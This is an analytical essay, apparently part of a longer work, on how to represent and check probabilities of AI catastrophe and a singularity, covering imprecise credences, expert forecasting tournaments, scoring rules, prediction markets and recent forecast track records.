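Even if the list of hypotheses is complete, we may know nothing about which one is true. The philosopher of science John Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that a single probability can't express this ignorance. The probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation must add up to 100%, so low support for one always means high support for the other, leaving no way to represent evidence that supports neither.

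In Norton's example, a physical quantity can take any of infinitely many values and we have no idea which. We have to give some values higher probabilities than others, since infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 100%. Suppose we give the 135th value 0.095% and the 136th 0.005%, and evidence later rules out all the others. Bayes' theorem preserves the ratio of 19 to 1, so we become 95% sure of the 135th value. The evidence never favoured it over the 136th, and we prefer it only because of the probabilities we chose in ignorance.

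Norton also describes an "inductive disjunctive fallacy", in which someone gives a small probability to each of many possibilities they know nothing about, then adds them up to nearly 100%. He thinks Bostrom commits it in the simulation argument. We have no evidence about which observer we are, so in Norton's view the claim that we are one of the many simulated observers has no more support than the claim that we are any particular one of them. He accepts probabilities where physical facts justify them, as in radioactive decay, but finds no such facts behind the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

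His alternative assigns the same value, which he calls I, to every proposition that the evidence leaves completely open. These values don't have to add up to a fixed sum. This removes the doomsday argument's reason for favoring an early end. SSA gives each birth rank a probability of 1/N only because the probabilities of all N ranks must add up to 100%. Without that requirement, our rank rules out total numbers of people smaller than the rank itself but fits all other totals equally well.

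Norton's approach has serious drawbacks. If our evidence about the date of a singularity were completely neutral, "in 2031" and "sometime in the next thousand years" would both have the value I. Most people would rather bet on the second, but the shared value doesn't reflect how much better that bet is. Norton also admits that he has no complete logic for both neutral and unfavourable evidence. Forecasters need one, because the evidence about AI is partly neutral and partly unfavourable.

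### A set of priors

Yann Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, keeps Bayes' theorem but replaces the single prior with imprecise credences, which represent a person's belief by a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members each update by Bayes' theorem, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. Imprecise credences can express the difference between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, as one of Davidson's reviewers wanted to do. Every member gives the fair coin a 50% chance of heads, while their probabilities for the coin of unknown bias may range from almost 0 to almost 100%.

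Benétreau-Dupin applies this to a version of the doomsday argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, which doesn't use any evidence about dangers to humanity. Gott's prior for the total number of humans falls as 1/N, and SSA adds another factor of 1/N. For someone with birth rank r, this gives a 95% probability that the total will be below 20 × r, or 1.2 trillion for a rank of 60 billion. Benétreau-Dupin objects that we shouldn't be able to learn this much from nothing.

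He replaces Gott's prior with a set of priors that fall as 1/N^γ, for every γ above 1. He states that the upper bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the 95% bound is r × 20^(1/γ), which rises only to Gott's own 20 × r. His conclusion does hold if the set also includes flatter priors, such as ones that are practically level up to some maximum and then drop, and he sees no reason to exclude any prior that decreases towards zero.

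| Prior for the total number of humans | 95% upper bound after learning one's rank |
|---|---|
| Falls as 1/N² | 270 billion |
| Falls as 1/N (Gott) | 1.2 trillion |
| Level up to 10^15 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Level up to 10^20 | 3 × 10^19 |

A set that includes a level prior for every possible maximum has no upper bound, so its members agree on no prediction at all.

This solution depends on real ignorance about N. In Leslie's version of the argument, ordinary evidence supplies the prior. If the total number of humans will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, a person's birth rank favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Suppose the committee's priors for the smaller total range from 1% to 50%. After the update, they range from 91% to 99.9%, and every member expects an early end. To avoid this, the committee would need members with priors below about 0.1%, who would have to be very confident that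 war, disease and AI will not end humanity early. Benétreau-Dupin points to Neal's method as the way to cancel Leslie's version.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, proposes something simpler for AI. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and then asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

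Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are known to have none, so up to four could have one, which makes the Plausibility of a star 4/6. The probability is 1/3 if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Belief and Plausibility follow from what we have seen, but the probability needs that extra assumption. Laplace's rule would give each hidden side a 40% chance of having a star, which makes the probability of a star on the next roll 37%.

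For AI risk, Lohn would record each expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For a star on the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The table shows what different triplets imply. The first four are Lohn's examples with his probabilities, and the probability in the last row comes from the formula.

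| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.9% | 25% |
| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows describe experts who would both answer "25%", although one has a great deal of evidence and the other has almost none. The third and fourth describe experts whose probabilities differ 250-fold, as those of two groups in one study did. These experts see equally strong evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. A policymaker who heard only the probabilities would miss this.

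The last row shows that Lohn's formula, because it ignores I, gives a probability of 100% whenever N is zero, even if an expert has only one part in a thousand of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. Ignoring I works tolerably for a die with three visible sides but very badly when nearly everything is hidden.

To combine experts' estimates, a forecaster must also choose a rule. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. If the rest of each triplet is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the most common method, Dempster's rule, keeps only the cases in which the two agree. They agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or 4%. Yager's rule instead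 counts their disagreement as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Neither rule applies when experts have read the same papers, as AI experts often have, because their evidence is then not independent. Lohn recommends something closer to an average in that case.

Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that choosing C and N involves as much guessing about the unknowable as choosing a probability does. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. Those questions are useful even to someone who never calculates a Plausibility.

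### Learning and deciding with a range

A common objection to sets of priors is that they make complete ignorance permanent. The table shows what happens to three sets of credences in an intelligence explosion after evidence that favours it by 3 to 1, and after evidence that favours it by 1,000 to 1.

| Credences in the set | After 3 to 1 | After 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 25% to 75% | 99.1% to 99.9% |
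| 1% to 99% | 3% to 99.7% | 91% to 99.999% |
| Everything between 0 and 100% | Everything between 0 and 100% | Everything between 0 and 100% |

In the last row, each committee member learns, but for any piece of evidence some member is stubborn enough to stay near zero, so the set that best represents knowing nothing never changes. Benétreau-Dupin excludes such dogmatic members by limiting the priors. That restores learning, but the forecaster then has to justify two endpoints instead of the one number that a Bayesian with a single prior has to justify. Moderately strong evidence can also widen a range, as in the first row, where the width grows from 40 percentage points to 50.

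One recent argument for imprecise credences about AI suggests how wide the range of probabilities should be. It holds that an intuitive forecast can be only as precise as the process behind it is reliable, and that intuitions about AGI have had little feedback from similar events. The range should therefore widen gradually as questions become less like those people have practice with. A critic may answer that forecasters have coped fairly well with increasingly unusual questions. That record shows they can reach some precision in certain fields, but not how much of it carries over to machines more capable than people. The argument supports using a range rather than a single number, but it doesn't determine whether the range should be 10% to 50% or 1% to 90%.

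Ranges can also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents an AI disaster that would cost 100, so it is worth taking if the disaster's probability is above 10%. A government's range is 2% to 30%. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 30 at worst and 2 at best. A government that compares the worst cases takes the precaution, and one that compares the best cases doesn't. A third rule rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range, and here it permits both. Benétreau-Dupin lists five such rules, and the theory of imprecise credences doesn't determine which one to use. If the range were 15% to 40%, all three rules above would favour the precaution, so the government wouldn't need a more exact number.

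Defenders of single probabilities reply that the government must do something, and whatever it does implies odds. Violet Hour quotes a writer named Arden, who argues similarly that we have to set priorities anyway and will use some rough sense of probability to do it, so we will reason better if we state the number. Violet Hour likes the argument but thinks it holds only if we have already considered the right possibilities. The newcomer at the poker table, for example, would do best to ask about the rules.

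The reply also overstates what we can infer about the odds from a single choice. A government that declines the precaution acts as if the probability of disaster were below 10%, but we can't tell from that choice whether it is 9% or 0.001%. We can learn more from a series of choices, but a series can also lead someone with a range of credences to miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet wins 15 if a singularity happens before 2040 and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a second bet wins 15 if it doesn't and loses 10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Anyone with a single credence accepts at least one, since the first is favourable above 40% and the second below 60%. Someone whose range is 20% to 80% may refuse each bet when it comes, because some members of the committee expect to lose on it. Elga has used bets of this kind to argue against imprecise credences. Their defenders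 can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them as a pair, which every member of the committee would accept.

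## Whether the forecasts can be justified and checked

A government that acts on a forecast needs a reason to trust it, whether the forecast is one number or a range. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can give such a reason for estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to use a forecast to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, the forecaster must be able to justify the number to people who doubt it.

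### Past events, theory and judgment

Insurers' estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents they count, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. People have proposed estimating the risk of extinction from AI by comparison with events such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons can be used to estimate the chance that someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

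A tested theory can justify a forecast of something that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Estimates of that amount differ enormously, and the amount has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

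The remaining basis for these forecasts is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the probabilities in this case vary by orders of magnitude, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. Their main evidence is a tournament they consider the best exercise of its kind.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then tried to persuade the other group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations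 and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, because the results would not be known until 2100.

The table shows the estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially moved the other side in four months, although the organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. The odds implied by the two groups' medians differ by a factor of about eight. New evidence that both groups interpreted in the same way would multiply both odds equally and leave that factor unchanged. To converge, one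 group would have had to learn something the other already knew, or change its mind about what the existing evidence showed.

The results also depend on who took part. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, where worry about AI is common. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of the question matters too. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not measure it.

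Estimates also differ between groups. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a similar question, which an audience at Harvard answered before an event on AI risk. The audience had chosen to attend, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that the same kind of selection inflates estimates throughout the field, because people who find AI terrifyingly powerful are more likely to work on it. Selection may also lower some estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried, but neither pattern shows which group is right.

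### How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggeration

We often trust forecasters because of their track records, even if they can't explain their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. To explain why, they use the two most common scoring rules. For each forecast, the penalty is:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

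Brier score = (probability given to the event − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

In their example, forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1%. The table shows each forecaster's penalty for an event with a true probability of 0.1%.

| Penalty | F says 0.1% | G says 1% |
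|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, if it doesn't happen | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic, if it happens | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Logarithmic, on average | 0.0079 | 0.0146 |
| Brier, on average | 0.00100 | 0.00108 |

F does better on average, but only slightly. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for F and G to differ at all. Over all events, F's average advantage is then about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck makes the penalties for single forecasts vary by about 0.5 and 0.2, which hides these differences until there are enough forecasts to average it out. For a 95% chance that F outscores G, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. (They leave out constant factors, which would raise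 the figures to about two billion and two trillion.)

These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would affect both equally, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a test limited to such events could need only about 1,000 forecasts. A larger exaggeration is easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a probability of 1%, and another gives each a probability of one in a million. If none of them happens, that result had a 5% chance according to the first forecaster and was almost certain according to the second. The scoring rules could therefore expose the exaggeration, but nobody has 300 independent events that resemble extinction from AI.

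Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster considers risks of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally credible. They minimise their expected penalty by reporting the average, 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. But 3.4% is also the overall probability that their beliefs imply, and the right number for calculating an expected loss. Reporting it is a bias only if the 10% estimate did not deserve a third of the weight.

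Paying forecasters to predict one another's answers, as the tournament did, gave good results in studies of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters of AI risk can now guess close to the published medians of 3% and 0.38%, so later estimates could converge on them without new evidence.

### What carries over to a singularity

Supporters of these forecasts reply that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if such risks are too uncertain to estimate. They answer that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reason to reject the restrictions, but not a reason to believe that restrictions would increase the risk.

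Two people who state their forecasts as numbers, rather than with words like "unlikely", can also work out more exactly what would change their minds. Suppose one gives human extinction from AI a probability of one in a million and the other gives it 10%. The first gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off America's electricity for a day, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first person can raise their estimate of extinction at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. The second can raise theirs to at most 12.5%, because they already expected the attack.

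A third reply is that a changing forecast is useful even for an unusual event. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This example is weaker support for forecasts of extinction, because the invasion forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the outcome within months.

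A singularity forecast shares some of these weaknesses. It has no good comparison class, which is why Davidson's priors for AGI ranged so widely, and no tested theory describes how fast AI would improve once AI did the research itself. But the argument about F and G does not apply, because people who disagree about a singularity usually disagree about probabilities such as 20% and 50%. If the right probability is 20% for each of 25 independent questions, a forecaster who says 20% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 50%. Unless the singularity killed everyone, people could also check whether the forecast was right.

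Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because a forecaster can build a track record on them, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

### Bets on the end of the world

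Prediction markets offer another way to hold forecasters to account. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and its price serves as an estimate of the probability. This fails for extinction because no one would be left to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out would have a price of zero even if every trader thought extinction had a 50% chance. The opposite contract would be worth as much as a guaranteed dollar, because it pays in every future in which anyone can spend the money.

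A singularity that people survived would distort the price in a less obvious way. With P for the probability that traders give the singularity, and v for the value of a dollar after it compared with a dollar in a world without it, the price of the contract is:

price = P × v / (P × v + 1 − P)

The table assumes that every trader gives the singularity a probability of 50%.

| Value of a dollar after the singularity | Price of the contract |
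|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody is alive or money has no use | 0 cents |
| A tenth, because everyone is far richer | 9 cents |
| The same | 50 cents |
| Three times as much, because traders have lost their wages | 75 cents |

A price of 9 cents could mean that traders think a singularity is improbable or that they expect it to make money matter less. To work out the probability from the price, we need to know v, how much money would matter after a singularity, and estimating v requires a forecast of what life would be like then.

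People can still bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. Suppose a pessimist gives extinction by 2030 a 20% chance and an optimist gives it 1%. The optimist pays $100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum in 2030 if both are alive. Ignoring interest, the pessimist expects to gain if that sum is below $125, and the optimist expects to gain if it is above $101. But this is a loan, so the sum they agree on also depends on whether the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay, and the pessimist has to want extra money soon.

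In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira discusses a related challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asks why people who expect disaster don't short the market. A short seller profits when share prices fall. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can benefit only if prices fall early enough to leave time to spend the money. If AI companies boom until the last day, a short seller who is right about extinction loses money before it happens.

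### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of a singularity can also affect whether one happens. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same post urges companies and governments to slow down. If they do, the AI may not arrive in 2027, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

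A simple model shows how this affects the number itself. Suppose the chance of such an AI in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown equals whatever probability the forecasters publish. If they publish 60%, the probability falls to 30%. If they anticipate this and publish 30%, fewer people are alarmed and it rises to 45%. Only 40% comes out equal to itself:

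0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

Publishing a forecast that powerful AI is close can also make it more likely, because the forecast may attract investors and frighten rival countries into a race. Suppose a race starts only if the published probability is above 40%, and the chance of superhuman AI is 60% with a race and 20% without one. A published forecast of 60% would then be correct, and so would one of 20%. Forecasters can't use evidence about AI to choose between the two numbers, because either would be correct once published.

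Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by giving separate probabilities for a world with a slowdown and a world without one. We will see only one of those worlds, so one of the two probabilities will go unchecked. These conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. Governments might order a slowdown only when superhuman AI already looks close. Such AI could then be more probable in worlds with a slowdown than in those without, even though the slowdown delays it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw. It also reports that AI systems now equal the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when researchers tested them about a year earlier.

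### The record so far

Shorter-range forecasts don't face these obstacles, and many can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

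| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are not independent, since one unexpectedly fast improvement in language models could explain them all. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The most favourable single result gives less than 4 to 1.

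The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The AI and climate experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

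*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares how well different groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders said would take six months usually took six to 18 months. Although Todd had argued for short timelines, he still set several of his own estimates too low.

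| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

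The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later reported a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming a constant yearly chance over 15 years, that implies a chance of about 6% in the first year. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids.

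Todd attributes part of his error to not knowing whether the faster pace of AI improvement since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This is a reasonable way to average over two hypotheses, but if one of them turns out to be right, many of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So people underestimated the abilities that matter for Good's intelligence explosion, but not the growth in output that would mark Hanson's jump.

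### Where forecasters stood in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts for a demanding kind of AGI. The system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

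If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' figures imply a probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057. The same experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is roughly the scale of Hanson's earlier jumps.

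The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. That report led some forecasters to change their forecasts substantially. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they estimated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up so soon had been less than 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that extinction forecasts mostly reflect people's priors because so little evidence bears on them. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion clearly do respond to evidence, but this episode also shows that the forecasters' added confidence in August was a poor guide to their accuracy.

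Not everyone moved as far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gives more than 50% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI researchers could keep making AI much better with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil doubts that the evidence for this is strong enough, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

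### From short-range success to long-range trust

The tournament's results so far don't show whose long-run forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. One likely reason is that the most and least worried participants had agreed closely on 45 shorter-range indicators. Outcomes that both sides considered equally probable can't show which side is right about the rest of the century.

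Forecasting has a good general record, but over periods much shorter than 24 years, so the record doesn't show how accurate anyone is that far ahead. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A 2026 study of about a million questions found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

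In the tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such an algorithm. A singularity in Good's or Hanson's sense would break the trend, and success at extending trends is no evidence about when a trend will break.

Short-range results are more useful when the rival views imply different results. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Suppose he gives this a 55% chance and Erdil gives it 10%. If it happens, the odds shift towards Kokotajlo's view by a factor of 5.5, and if it doesn't, they shift towards Erdil's by a factor of 2. Someone who now finds the two views equally credible would end 2027 with 85% credence in Kokotajlo's view if it happens, and 67% in Erdil's if it doesn't.
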